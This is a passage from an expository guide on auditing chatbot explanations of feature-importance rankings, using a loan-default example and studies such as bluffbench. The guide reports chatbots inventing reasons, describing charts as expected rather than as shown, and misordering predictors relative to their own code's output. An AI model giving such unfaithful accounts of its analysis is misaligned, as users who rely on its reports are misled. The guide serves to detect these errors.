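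A chatbot can invent a reason for a result and still report the result correctly. When Claude explained the "paradox" at the eye hospital, the figure it gave matched the output, but its explanation didn't come from the output.

A user can look for accounts in which every predictor is said to support the decision, and compare the stated directions with the signs in the output. The running example has no signs to compare, because permutation importance doesn't give a direction. If the chatbot writes that longer loans raise the risk of default, the claim may be right, but it didn't come from the importance scores.

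### Misread charts

If the code draws a chart without printing the scores, the model has to read them off the chart. Simon Couch and Sara Altman, who work on data-analysis software, built a test called bluffbench to see whether models describe what a chart shows or what they expect it to show.

Couch and Altman (2025) secretly altered eleven well-known example tables for *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*. In one, which lists cars with their horsepower and fuel economy, they subtracted each car's horsepower from the highest value in the table, so the chart showed fuel economy rising with horsepower. They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to plot the data and describe the result. All three reported that fuel economy fell as horsepower rose.

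Another thirteen tables contained invented data with suggestive names. In one, exam scores had almost no relation to hours of study, except for a cluster of very high scores at 20 to 25 hours a week. The models did better on these tables, scoring roughly 50 to 65%. Couch and Altman still found that discouraging, because they thought a typical data scientist would notice such a cluster more than half the time.

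To test whether the models misdescribed charts because they couldn't see the patterns, Altman and Couch (2026), in *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*, gave the tables and columns neutral names such as "df", "x" and "y". With these names, Claude Opus 4.5 described 92% of the charts correctly, GPT-5.2 100% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. The models could see the patterns well enough when the names gave no hint of what to expect.

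Altman and Couch also had a second copy of the model describe the chart without access to the conversation and pass its description to the first copy. These descriptions were fairly accurate, but the first copy usually doubted or ignored them. In one case it read that diamond prices fell with size and still reported that they rose. Since the description was text, trouble reading images wasn't the only cause of the error.

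Newer models do much better on this test. *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* (Couch and Altman, 2026) reports that the best score on the altered tables rose from 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Most of Fable's failures came after a safety filter passed the request to an older model, so 73% may understate what Fable can do. On the other hand, articles about bluffbench may now be in the training data, and newer models may recognise the test.

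Posit, the company where Couch and Altman work, has since tried the same trick in longer and messier sessions, and it mostly failed to fool current models (Posit, 2026). When Posit told models to transform a variable themselves, then tampered with the result so that the chart showed the original pattern, the models reliably noticed. Expectation is therefore a much weaker explanation for a misread chart in 2026 than it was a year earlier, at least with the strongest models.

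Models still miss small details in charts. In Posit's successor test, bluffbench2, the charts contain realistic faults, such as a stuck sensor or missing values filled in along a straight line. The best models scored 16%. This time, Posit mostly attributes the low scores to poor visual perception, because models consistently pointed out the faults when Posit made them slightly more obvious. Models were also less likely to notice a fault after adding a fitted line to the chart without being asked.

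None of these results is specific to bar charts of importance scores. If they apply to such charts, a current model should detect that the bar for loan amount (0.035) is longer than the bar for savings (0.012), but it might not detect that the bar for duration (0.062) is longer than the bar for the checking account (0.058).

If the record contains a chart but no printed scores, the model may have misread the chart. Precise figures in the account are then suspect, because the model had to estimate them. ChatGPT made this kind of error when it misread a correlation in the laptop data.

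### When accounts follow the numbers

There is also good evidence that models often report what they are given. At the eye hospital, Claude's summaries used the figures from its own code even where the published study had better ones. In the Van den Bulck study, every model stated at least 90% of personal details correctly on every dataset. When Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues gave models false tables, the models mostly kept the false order.

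A model's accuracy seems to depend on the type of claim. It can copy a figure such as 48 months unchanged, but it usually has to turn a rank into a phrase like "the most influential factor" and work out where each phrase belongs. All five models in the Van den Bulck study did worse on positions in the ranking than on personal details, by between 6 and 23 percentage points. The models were also not allowed to quote the SHAP values, whereas the summaries at the eye hospital could repeat the printed figures. So an account with accurate figures may still have its predictors in the wrong order.

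### Telling the causes apart

Asking the chatbot why it changed the order produces a self-explanation that also needs testing. A better approach is to change the chatbot's input and see whether the error goes away. Each attempt needs a new conversation so that the chatbot can't copy its earlier ranking. Each attempt should also be repeated several times, because the same prompt can produce different wording and a different order.

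A simple first check is to ask the chatbot for a ranking without giving it any data. If it answers with checking account, duration, savings, amount and age, the same order as in its faulty explanation, it is more likely that the explanation came from a guess. Only pairs of predictors whose order differs between the guess and the code's output help show which one the explanation came from. Age is last in both, so its position in the explanation doesn't help.

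Another option is to replace the names in the printed table with F1 to F5 and ask for the order again. If the chatbot now gets the order right every time, the names were probably causing the error. Pasting in only the relabelled scores is safer than renaming the columns of the full dataset, because a column's contents can reveal what it measures.

Behkamal and colleagues replaced the column names with neutral ones in their comparison of rankings. For the shoulder operations, ChatGPT-4o ranked the eight predictors in the same order with and without the real names, so the researchers concluded that it had relied mainly on patterns in the data. But the diabetes column contained the entries "insulin" and "non-insulin", so a neutral name would have done little to disguise it.

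In the prostate cancer data, two measures of spread to the lymph nodes swapped first and third place when the predictors' names were removed. The study has only one ranking with the names and one without, so the swap could be an effect of the names or just variation between two answers.

Altering the table tests more directly whether a chatbot is ranking by expectation. The tester keeps the real names but swaps two scores, so that age has 0.062 and duration 0.004, then asks for a ranking. A chatbot that follows the table will put age first. One that still puts duration near the top is relying on something else. The original table can't show this as clearly, because a good guess would mostly match a faithful reading. A chatbot that reports the altered scores correctly passes the test, even if it adds that they look surprising.

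A tester can check for justification by giving the chatbot the same signed scores twice. The first time, the tester asks only for a list of the predictors with their order and direction, without mentioning the decision. The second time, the tester asks why the bank refused the loan. If the chatbot describes favourable predictors as problems only in the second version, the request for a reason is the likely cause. The test works best when all the leading predictors are favourable, because that is when an accurate answer differs most from a convenient one.

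Giving the chatbot the printed scores instead of the chart is a way to test for a suspected chart error. If the order is still wrong, the chart wasn't the only problem. If it is now right, the chart may have been hard to read, or its labels may have misled the model. Redrawing the chart with neutral names separates these two possibilities, as it did for Altman and Couch. In the running example, amount and savings are the better pair to check, because the bars for duration and the checking account are so close in length that a person might confuse them too.

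## Obtaining a computed ranking that can serve as the standard

A loan officer who finds that the chatbot's ranking differs from the code's output still has to decide which ranking to use. The printed scores can serve as the standard only after someone has checked the code, the columns, the rows and the importance measure, and worked out which differences between scores are large enough to trust.

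### Rerunning the code

To check a computed ranking, an analyst can save the program, the data file, everything the program printed, and the versions of the libraries it used, and then run the program again in a clean session. A chatbot's session keeps variables from earlier steps, so the final program may depend on a table that was filtered in one of them. In a clean session, that program will crash or print different scores, and either result shows that a step is missing.

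Holding back rows, growing a random forest and shuffling columns all use random numbers. A seed is a number that fixes their sequence, so two runs with the same seed, data and software should normally print the same scores. If the original program set no seed, the rerun won't match exactly. If duration scored 0.062 in the first run, a score of 0.060 in the rerun is close enough, but 0.020 suggests that the saved program isn't the one that produced the output. Choosing the seed before looking at any scores prevents people from trying several seeds and stopping when a favourite predictor comes first.

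### Matching scores to columns

Rerunning a program repeats any mistakes in it. One easily missed mistake can occur when the program converts categories to numbers, as the model requires for checking account and savings in the running example. scikit-learn's ColumnTransformer, a common tool for this step, puts the converted columns in the order in which the programmer listed the conversions, followed by any untouched columns. If the program then labels the scores with the column names in their original order, most of the labels are wrong.

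| Column the model received | Score | Name the program printed |
|---|---|---|
| Checking account | 0.058 | Loan duration |
| Savings | 0.012 | Checking account |
| Loan duration | 0.062 | Loan amount |
| Loan amount | 0.035 | Savings |
| Age | 0.004 | Age |

Sorted by score, this output ranks amount first, then duration, savings, checking account and age. Suppose the chatbot ignores it and ranks the predictors by guessing from their names: duration, checking account, amount, savings, age. Only age is in the same position, so the chatbot's ranking is badly unfaithful to the output. But it happens to be exactly right about the fitted model, so a user who changed it to match the output would introduce errors.

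The safest fix is to take the names from the encoder itself, after the conversion. It also helps to count them. Some encoders make a separate column for each category, which produces more scores than names, and Python's usual way of pairing two lists stops at the end of the shorter one without an error message. (In that case it is better to shuffle the original column before the conversion, so that the checking account gets one score and not four.)

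A more direct test is to copy the outcome into the checking account column, as words so that the encoder still treats it as a category, and refit the model. The checking account should then have by far the highest score, but with the faulty labels the program would print that score beside "loan duration". Copying the outcome into the age column would not reveal the fault, because age is last in both lists.

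### Checking the formula and the rows

The next step is to check which predictors and rows the model used. A predictor that the lender records only after a missed payment, such as the number of reminder letters, will rank first only because the missed payment has already happened. The row count should make sense after every step, since a wrong boundary can drop cases without warning, as it did in the eye-hospital study.

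Data preparation needs the closest reading because small choices there can change the result. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six language models twelve years of records of public appointments in New Brunswick. They asked the models to write code that combined the files, marked reappointments, calculated each organisation's yearly reappointment rate and fitted a line relating that rate to the number of appointments. They tested each model with two prompt styles and four settings of temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies at random, and ran each of the 48 configurations ten times. Only 42 configurations were distinct, because one model accepts only one temperature.

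The fitted slopes varied in size and sign. Runs with the same settings sometimes gave different results, even at a temperature of zero. Most runs showed no clear relationship, matching a human analyst's conclusion, but a few would have led a reader to report one. The estimates fell into clusters, which Cui and Alexander trace to choices about sorting, missing values and which records to include. Their prompts left some of these choices open, as a manager's instructions would.

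This regression had only one predictor, so the study doesn't show how often a ranking would change. The models also wrote their code without seeing its results, whereas a chatbot with a sandbox can notice and fix some problems. Still, a ranking depends on the same kinds of preparation. Rerunning the saved code checks only one analysis, so it is also worth asking the chatbot the same question in several new conversations to see whether another reasonable analysis would rank the predictors differently. Cui and Alexander recommend using models from at least two companies.

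### A second implementation

Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *An Analyst-Inspector Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility of LLMs in Data Science*, tested a way to find choices that a description leaves out. One model, the analyst, describes the steps of its analysis and writes the code. A second model, the inspector, writes its own program from the description and basic details such as file names, without access to the analyst's code. Zeng and colleagues count the analysis as reproducible if both programs give the same result.

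The test covered 1,032 data-analysis tasks and five models from 2024 and 2025, with GPT-4o as the inspector. On the hardest of three sets of tasks, the reproducible share ranged from 13% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 72% for o3-mini, though those two results came from different prompting methods. On the easiest set, it ranged from 48% to 94%. A human expert checked 150 of the automated verdicts and agreed with 98.7% of them.

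Reproducible analyses were more often correct, but many were still wrong. When 72% of o3-mini's analyses on the hardest tasks were reproducible, only 37% of those were correct. Telling GPT-4o that an analysis had failed the inspection and asking for a new one raised the reproducible share on those tasks from 43% to 59%, but raised accuracy only from 25.9% to 26.4%. Two models can also make the same mistake, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. The method is good at showing that a description is incomplete, but it gives much weaker evidence that an analysis is correct.

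For a ranking of predictors, the inspector should get the data and the chatbot's description of its method, but not the scores or the ranking. The inspector will quickly find a vague description inadequate. For example, "I trained a random forest and looked at feature importance" fits at least two measures, which can rank the predictors differently.

### Four importance measures

For a linear model, the usual score is the standardised coefficient. A raw coefficient depends on the predictor's units, as the hazard ratios for starting vision did at the eye hospital. Standardising removes the units:

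$$b_j^{*} = b_j \,\frac{s_j}{s_y}$$

Here $b_j$ is the raw coefficient of predictor $j$, and $s_j$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations of that predictor and the outcome. The result is the change in the prediction, in standard deviations of the outcome, when the predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed. The ranking orders predictors by the absolute value of this result. This measure captures only straight-line effects, so if the youngest and oldest borrowers both default more often than the rest, age can have a coefficient near zero even though it helps predict default.

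Impurity decrease applies to models built from decision trees. A tree repeatedly splits the training rows into two groups, and impurity measures how mixed a group is. For a yes-or-no outcome, a common choice is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of defaults. Take 100 loans with 30 defaults, an impurity of 0.42. A split on duration gives 50 long loans with 25 defaults (0.50) and 50 short loans with 5 defaults (0.18). The average impurity is now 0.34, so duration earns 0.08. The full score adds up these amounts over every split on the predictor and averages over the trees:

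$$D_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\text{trees}}\ \sum_{\text{splits on } j}\frac{n_t}{n}\left(I_t-\frac{n_L}{n_t}I_L-\frac{n_R}{n_t}I_R\right)$$

$T$ is the number of trees, $n$ is the number of training rows, $n_t$ is the number of those rows that reach the split, and $L$ and $R$ mark the two groups the split makes. This score measures how much the predictor helped to sort the training rows.

Permutation importance is the measure in the running example. With the AUC, written $A$, and $B$ shuffles, its formula is

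$$P_j = A-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}A_{j,b}$$

where $A_{j,b}$ is the AUC after shuffle $b$ of column $j$. It measures how much this model's performance depends on the predictor.

Mean absolute SHAP value starts from single predictions. Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, give the standard formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

$$\phi_{ij}=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v_i(S\cup\{j\})-v_i(S)\bigr],\qquad M_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\phi_{ij}|$$

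Here $p$ is the number of predictors, $S$ runs over every set of predictors other than $j$, and $v_i(S)$ is the average prediction for loan $i$ given only the values of the predictors in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the predictors in $S$ come before $j$. $M_j$ averages the absolute values of predictor $j$'s contributions over $n$ loans, so it measures how far $j$ typically moves the predictions in either direction.

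The SHAP formula doesn't use the outcomes. If a model relies heavily on a meaningless predictor, that predictor changes the predictions and gets a high SHAP score. Its permutation importance on new loans will be about zero, or even negative, because those changes don't improve the predictions. Both scores are correct, but they measure different things, so a standard has to include the measure used as well as the order of the predictors.

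### Why the rows have to be held out

Impurity decrease has a known fault that can put pure noise near the top. In *Random forest variable importance in R*, DataScience+ added four columns of random values to a table of 2,583 large buildings in Chicago and predicted each building's energy use. By impurity decrease, a random column with 50 categories ranked second of nine, ahead of the building's location, floor area and age. By permutation importance it ranked eighth. (The author of the article is an AI that publishes without a human editor, but the article includes its code and uses public data, so anyone can check it.)

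A column with 50 categories gives a tree a huge number of possible splits, and some will separate the training rows well by luck. These lucky splits inflate the column's impurity decrease because it is calculated on the same rows the tree used to choose them. The permutation scores were calculated on rows that were not used to train each tree, where the lucky splits no longer helped. The impurity decrease for a random column rose from about 121,000 with two categories to 1,449,000 with 50.

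*Beware Default Random Forest Importances* (Parr, Turgutlu and colleagues, 2018) reports the same problem. A random column ranked above the number of bedrooms as a predictor of interest in New York apartments. Impurity decrease was the default in the main random forest tools for Python and R, so a chatbot that writes the shortest possible program is likely to print it and may label it only "importance".

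Permutation importance can also overrate noise if the program shuffles the training rows, because the model has partly memorised them. Parr and colleagues therefore insist on using rows that the model did not learn from. Even then, the model's settings affect the result. In the Chicago test, one forest program treated categories by default as if they came in a meaningful order, and leaving that setting on raised the noise column's permutation importance from 6.5 to 91.6, above that of a real predictor. Adding a random column to the user's own table is an easy check, and any predictor that doesn't clearly score higher than that column doesn't belong in a ranking.

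### Two nearly identical predictors

Suppose a table contains a loan's duration and its number of monthly instalments, which are almost equal. A third predictor, savings, is unrelated to either. To keep the arithmetic simple, the outcome is a risk score equal to duration plus 0.7 times savings. Each predictor follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Permutation importance is the rise in the average squared error.

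Model A uses duration and ignores instalments, while Model B splits the weight equally between the two. Their predictions are practically identical, so you could not choose between the models by testing their accuracy.

| Predictor | Permutation, model A | Permutation, model B | Mean absolute SHAP, model A | Mean absolute SHAP, model B | Remove and refit, either model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |
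| Instalments | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Savings | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Duration ranks first in model A, where instalments look worthless, and savings rank first in model B. Permutation importance depends on the square of the weight here, so halving duration's weight cuts its score to a quarter. One common version of SHAP fills in unknown predictors without regard to the known ones, and its score for duration falls by half. Another version uses the known predictors to infer the unknown ones, and would give duration and instalments 0.40 each in both models.

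The last column shows the effect of removing a predictor and fitting a new model. Removing either duration or instalments does not hurt the new model, because each can replace the other. Parr and colleagues call this drop-column method the "ground truth" for importance, but it is only the ground truth for whether a predictor is replaceable. A lender who removed both predictors because each scored zero would lose the most important information in the table. Shuffling the two columns together, so that each loan's pair of values stays intact, gives 2.00 in both models and ranks the pair above savings. The standard should therefore treat near-copies as one entry.

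Shuffling only one of two linked columns also creates impossible rows, such as a six-month loan with 48 instalments. The training data contained nothing like these rows, so the model's predictions for them may be erratic. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) give an extreme case in which a model subtracts one predictor from an exact copy of it. The difference is always zero in real data, so neither column affects the predictions. Shuffling one of the columns triples the model's error, which gives that column a high score even though it is unrelated to the outcome.

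So a correlated predictor's score can be too low or too high. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) calls unrestricted shuffling flawed for this reason and proposes versions that keep the shuffled values plausible. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) recommends alternatives such as fitting a new model after the shuffle, and warns that they all take more computing. The increase is trivial for five predictors and a thousand loans.

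### When measures disagree

Ewald and colleagues show that a single model can have two different rankings of its predictors. They fitted a random forest to 731 days of bicycle rentals and computed both permutation importance and drop-column importance. Both measures ranked temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011 among the top six predictors, but in different orders.

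*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) gave this problem its name. It compared six methods of explaining single predictions on four datasets, including the German credit data. In one test, which used a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods gave broadly opposite rankings of the predictors for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German credit data, perhaps because it has more predictors to rank.

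Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had often run into disagreements between explanation methods. In a separate online study, participants were asked how they resolve these disagreements, and in 86% of responses they either gave an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no answer. These results concern single predictions, and four of the six methods don't work on random forests, so the results don't show how often averaged scores for a loan table would disagree.

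Ewald and colleagues point out that some people in that study chose the method whose result matched their intuition. This habit would be particularly bad when checking a chatbot, because a chatbot's mistaken ranking often resembles what an informed person would expect. Anyone who tries several measures and keeps the result that seems most sensible is therefore likely to agree with the mistake. It is better to choose the measure before reading the chatbot's explanation.

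An importance method also may not describe its own model well. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) tested SHAP and LIME in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*. LIME approximates a model near one case with a simple linear model. Metamorphic testing checks software when nobody knows the right answer, by testing whether relationships that should hold between its results do hold. For example, changing the top-ranked predictor should move the prediction more than changing the bottom-ranked one by the same amount.

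On California house prices, both methods failed this check in 6% of cases. On red wine quality, SHAP failed in 26% and LIME in 20%. A stricter check required the top two predictors' scores to be in the right proportion. The failure rates were 51% for SHAP and 33% for LIME on houses, and about 70% for both on wines.

Spieker and colleagues caution that a method can fail the check without being at fault. In a linear model, a predictor's usual SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. A loan of exactly average length therefore gets a SHAP value of zero for duration, however strong the effect of duration is. Adding six months would still change the prediction, so SHAP would fail the check even though it followed its formula correctly. The stricter check has the same problem. The failures are better read as a warning against using SHAP scores to estimate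 how much a prediction would change than as an error rate for SHAP.

### Measuring stability

The standard deviations in the running example measure only the variation between repeated shuffles. Duration leads the checking account by 0.004, and results from single shuffles have a standard deviation of 0.006 for either column. If the shuffles are independent, ten of each column leave a margin of error of about 0.005 on the difference, so the order is uncertain. A thousand of each would cut the margin to about 0.0005, well below duration's lead. But the extra shuffles use the same model and held-out loans, so they can't show whether the order would hold for a different model or different loans.

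A different set of held-out loans might have given a different ranking. Neuhof and Benjamini computed SHAP rankings for one fitted model of bicycle rentals on 1,000 samples of 50 observations each. The ranking was the same in 69.4% of the samples, and another 29.1% gave that ranking with month and working day swapped.

A different set of training loans might also have produced a different model. The R package *xplainfi* (2026) distinguishes a predictor's importance to one fitted model from its importance to the learner, meaning the method that fits models. To measure importance to the learner, the program repeatedly splits the data, each time fitting a new model to one part and computing the scores on the other. The user in the running example asked which facts best predict default, rather than which ones one particular forest used, so the learner's ranking is the better standard.

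Refits can change the order a great deal when predictors overlap. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that when predictors are interchangeable, no ranking based on a single model can be faithful to the model, stable across refits and complete. Models A and B above show why, since they predict equally well but rank the predictors differently. Caraker and colleagues also say that the order of two interchangeable predictors can flip in up to half of refits, and they report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their paper is a preprint with some very strong claims, and the figure of one half applies only to predictors that are truly interchangeable. But their advice to average over at least 25 refits and to report ties is sensible.

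Changing only the seed isn't enough for ordinary logistic regression, which gives practically the same model with every seed. The training rows have to change too. One way to change them is the bootstrap, which draws as many loans as the table has, with replacement, so some loans appear more than once and about 37% don't appear at all. The loans left out can serve as the held-out rows. Splitting the sample after drawing it would be a mistake, because copies of one loan could end up in both the training and held-out rows.

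*A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes* (2026) used the bootstrap to compare lists of the 100 diagnosis codes that best predict opioid use disorder. Lists based on SHAP values from a tree model typically shared about 87 codes from one bootstrap sample to the next, and lists from the elastic net, a kind of linear model, shared about 82. Two other methods produced much more stable lists.

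A ranking can stay the same across repeats and still be wrong. In the Chicago data, the noise column ranked second by impurity decrease in all eight repeats with new random numbers.

The usual margin of error is also too small for refits, because the training sets share most of their loans. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) recommends a correction, which *xplainfi* offers under the name Nadeau-Bengio. With $K$ random splits, it gives the average a variance of

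$$\left(\frac{1}{K}+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)s^2$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation over the splits. The usual formula has only the $1/K$. The correction rests on assumptions that often fail in practice, but it is better than none.

Suppose that across 20 splits of the loan data, each using 80% of the loans for training, duration leads the checking account by an average of 0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.008. The usual formula gives a 95% margin of 0.0037, just small enough to rank duration above the checking account. The corrected margin is 0.009, so the checking account could easily be ahead. Amount leads savings by 0.023, which exceeds both margins if the standard deviation is the same.

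### When to call two predictors tied

Two predictors are tied if the corrected margin of error around their difference includes zero. That margin should be calculated from the difference within each refit, as above, because two scores from the same refit often rise and fall together. Checking whether two separate error bars overlap doesn't account for this, so it can miss a difference or show a false one.

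Some cases need no calculation. *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (2026) reports random-forest scores over 100 splits of several student datasets. In one dataset, the top predictor averaged 0.193 and the next 0.068, with standard deviations of 0.015 and 0.007, so first place is secure. The predictors in seventh, eighth and ninth place all averaged 0.036, so any order among them is meaningless. In a smaller dataset, even second place was doubtful, with averages of 0.073 and 0.064 and standard deviations of 0.030 and 0.016.

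A difference can also be real but too small to matter. With a million loans, a lead of 0.0005 in AUC might be statistically significant, yet no lender would care about it. It makes sense to decide in advance on the smallest difference that matters, perhaps 0.005, and to treat two predictors as tied unless their difference can be shown to exceed it.

Five predictors make ten pairs, and comparing all ten makes a false difference more likely. Neuhof and Benjamini adjust for this and then give each predictor a range of ranks. Its best possible rank is one more than the number of predictors clearly above it. Its worst is the total number of predictors minus the number clearly below it. Their own tests keep the model fixed, but the same counting works with differences from refits.

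Giving each predictor a range of ranks is more accurate than sorting predictors into tied groups, because two predictors that each tie with a third may not tie with each other. Duration might tie with the checking account, and the checking account with amount, while duration clearly ranks above amount. Wide ranges don't show that predictors are equally important. With only 59 rows, almost all of them may tie because there is too little data to tell them apart.

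If the other neighbouring pairs in the running example keep their order as reliably as amount and savings do, duration and the checking account each get a range of first to second, and amount, savings and age are third, fourth and fifth. The chatbot's choice of the checking account for first place is then within the range, although it doesn't match the order the program printed. The chatbot also ranked savings above amount, which is wrong by both the ranges and the printed order.

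## Extracting the claims and scoring them

The chatbot's prose is difficult to compare with the checked ranking because it mixes ranks, directions, figures and explanations. A reader who already knows the output may also interpret the prose too generously. It helps to turn the prose into a table with one row per predictor before looking at the output again.

Suppose the chatbot in the running example worded its ranking like this:

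> The checking account is the strongest predictor of default (0.058). Loan duration comes second, since longer loans leave more time for something to go wrong. Savings matter too because they give borrowers a cushion, while the loan amount plays a smaller part. Age has little effect.

The table below has a dash wherever the paragraph makes no claim.

| Predictor | Stated rank | Stated direction | Stated value | Reason given |
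|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking account | 1 | – | 0.058 | – |
| Loan duration | 2 | Longer loans raise the risk | – | Longer loans leave more time for something to go wrong |
| Savings | 3 | More savings lower the risk | – | Savings give borrowers a cushion |
| Loan amount | 4 | – | – | – |
| Age | 5 | – | – | – |

In studies that explain a decision about one person, the value column holds that person's figure, such as a loan of 48 months. The running example covers a whole table of loans, so here the column holds any importance score the chatbot quotes.

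The table also needs a row for any predictor that the account mentions but the output doesn't include. Van den Bulck and colleagues told the models in their study that the prediction model had not used the students' health. GPT-4o-mini still mentioned health to 28% of the students in poor health, and nearly half of its remarks about health presented it as affecting the outcome. One account said that poor health "can significantly affect your ability to focus and perform well in school".

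### Vague wording, omissions and order of mention

Ranks are the hardest column to fill in, because people and chatbots often describe importance without numbering it. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) includes an account of a football match in which possession "slightly" improved a team's chances and shots at goal gave a "minor" boost. The account mentioned the two in the same order as the importance table, where possession ranked second and shots third. But "slightly" and "minor" mean much the same, so readers could disagree about whether the account had ranked them at all. A reworded version removed the doubt by calling possession the second most impactful factor and shots the third most important feature.

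Words that describe a predictor's strength can also contradict the order in which an account lists the predictors. One account about a student listed four predictors in the correct order but introduced the fourth, past class failures, with "most critically". The model that extracted the claims ranked failures second. He and Martens count this as a real error in the account, because a reader would also think failures mattered more than they did.

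Numbering the predictors in the order the account mentions them can misstate the chatbot's ranking if the prompt didn't ask it to make the order of importance clear. Without that instruction, the chatbot may list predictors in the order of the table's columns or put all the risks before all the strengths. He and Martens included the instruction in their prompt, and found only two accounts out of 100 in which the wording contradicted the order of mention.

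The safest rule is to take ranks from explicit comparisons first, such as "second", "followed by" or "more than". If there are none, the table can record a range. For example, if two predictors are already ranked above them, the predictors in "Savings and loan amount also matter" both get a rank of third to fourth, because the wording doesn't indicate which is higher. A rank based only on order of mention should be marked, so that the checker can calculate the scores with and without it.

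Predictors that an explanation leaves out need similar care. "The three most important predictors are the checking account, duration and savings" implies that the loan amount matters less than those three. "The checking account, duration and savings are important" doesn't imply this, because other predictors could be important too.

An omission can also distort the ranks of the remaining predictors. Suppose an explanation leaves out duration and ranks the checking account, amount, savings and age first to fourth. The output ranks them second to fifth, so all four positions are wrong even though every pair is in the correct order. The checker should therefore either renumber the output without the missing predictor or compare pairs.

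### A second model that doesn't see the answers

A person can fill in a table for five predictors in a few minutes. For hundreds of accounts, researchers use an extractor, a language model that reads each account and returns the table in a fixed format. The extractor gets the account and a description of each predictor, but not the correct ranks, signs or values, because with those it could interpret every vague phrase as matching the correct answer.

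The prompt that Van den Bulck and colleagues used lists the official name of each predictor and the code for each category. The extractor needs the official names because an account may call the checking account column "your balance". It must write "NaN" rather than guess when the account gives no value, and it must ignore averages. For example, one account compares a 48-month loan with an average of around 18 months among approved applicants, and only the 48 belongs in the table.

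That prompt is poorly suited to vague accounts. The extractor has to name the predictors in first, second and third place, so it can't record that predictors are tied or that the account doesn't give their order. A template for everyday chatbot answers should allow both. It should also list the predictors alphabetically, because listing them in order of importance would reveal the answers.

Ordinary code then compares the extracted table with the output. The simple rule that He and Martens use checks each rank, sign and value and reports any that differ. They decided against asking a language model to grade the accounts directly, because such grades depend heavily on the prompt and can be inconsistent. Separating extraction from comparison also lets a person who doubts a result see whether the extractor misread the account or the account was wrong.

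### How reliable extraction is

In 2024, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested extraction with GPT-4o. To make accounts with known errors, they shuffled the SHAP values among the predictors in 60 tables and had GPT-4o write an account of each. GPT-4o then extracted the claims, and comparing them with the unshuffled tables flagged all 60 accounts.

Next the researchers ran the comparison on 60 accounts that people had written, and it flagged eight. On inspection, seven contained real mistakes or wording that didn't make a rank or direction clear. The researchers assumed that the 52 unflagged accounts were correct, which left one false alarm among 53 correct accounts.

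The first result is not conclusive. The tables had four predictors, and only one in eight random orders differs from the original by a single swap of adjacent predictors. The test therefore probably included only seven or eight accounts with a ranking error as small as either swap in the running example. The test is also too small to rule out a miss rate of a few percent. The count of 53 correct accounts depends on this test too, because nobody reports checking the 52 by hand.

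Two years later, Van den Bulck and colleagues used Grok 4.20 to extract the claims. They chose it because language models tend to favour text from their own family, and its maker, xAI, had made none of the models that wrote the accounts. They checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct. The six errors were three wrong values, one wrong sign, one wrong selection of the top three predictors and one missed probability. At most one error therefore involved ranks, although this study's prompt had asked the writing models to focus on the ranking.

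The choice of extractor can change the result. He and Martens used five models to extract claims from the same 100 accounts, several times each. The share of positions that appeared correct ranged from 84.7% with Llama 3.3 to 92.2% with DeepSeek V3.2. The share for values varied less, from 98.8% to 99.5%. So two chatbots whose rank accuracy differs by a few points may be equally good if different extractors scored them.

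As accounts improve, false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms. If a chatbot misorders one account in nine and the extractor wrongly flags one in 53 correct accounts, a batch of 1,000 accounts produces about 111 true alarms and 17 false ones. If the chatbot misorders only one account in a hundred, there are 10 true alarms and 19 false ones. He and Martens saw this when they had five models each revise the 100 accounts for up to ten rounds. At the end, the extractors still flagged 27 of the 500 results, and the researchers attributed 23 of those flags to extraction mistakes. Having several extractors vote reduces such mistakes, but a person should still read a flagged account before anyone calls it wrong.

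### Accuracy, overlap and correlation

Rank, sign and value accuracy all use the same formula. For ranks, it is

$$\text{rank accuracy}=\frac{\text{number of predictors whose stated rank matches the output}}{\text{number of predictors whose rank the account states}}$$

Sign accuracy checks the direction of a predictor's effect instead of its rank, and value accuracy checks its data value. Van den Bulck and colleagues give credit for a correct sign even when the predictor is in the wrong position among the top three, so swapping two predictors doesn't also produce sign errors.

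The denominator matters when an account quotes few values. Suppose an account covers five predictors and quotes one value, which is wrong. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues leave out unstated values, so the value accuracy is 0%, whereas He and Martens count them as correct, which gives 80%. Neither choice is a mistake, but figures from the two methods aren't comparable.

Because the score leaves out unstated claims, an account that names only the top predictor can get 100%. Van den Bulck and colleagues therefore report completeness separately, as the share of the top predictors that the account mentions.

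Krishna and colleagues proposed several further scores for comparing two explanations of the same prediction. These scores work equally well for comparing an account with an output. The simplest is top-k overlap, which they call feature agreement. It is the number of predictors that appear in both top-$k$ lists, divided by $k$, and it ignores the order within each list. A stricter score, rank agreement, also requires each shared predictor to have the same position in both lists. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) uses the same measures.

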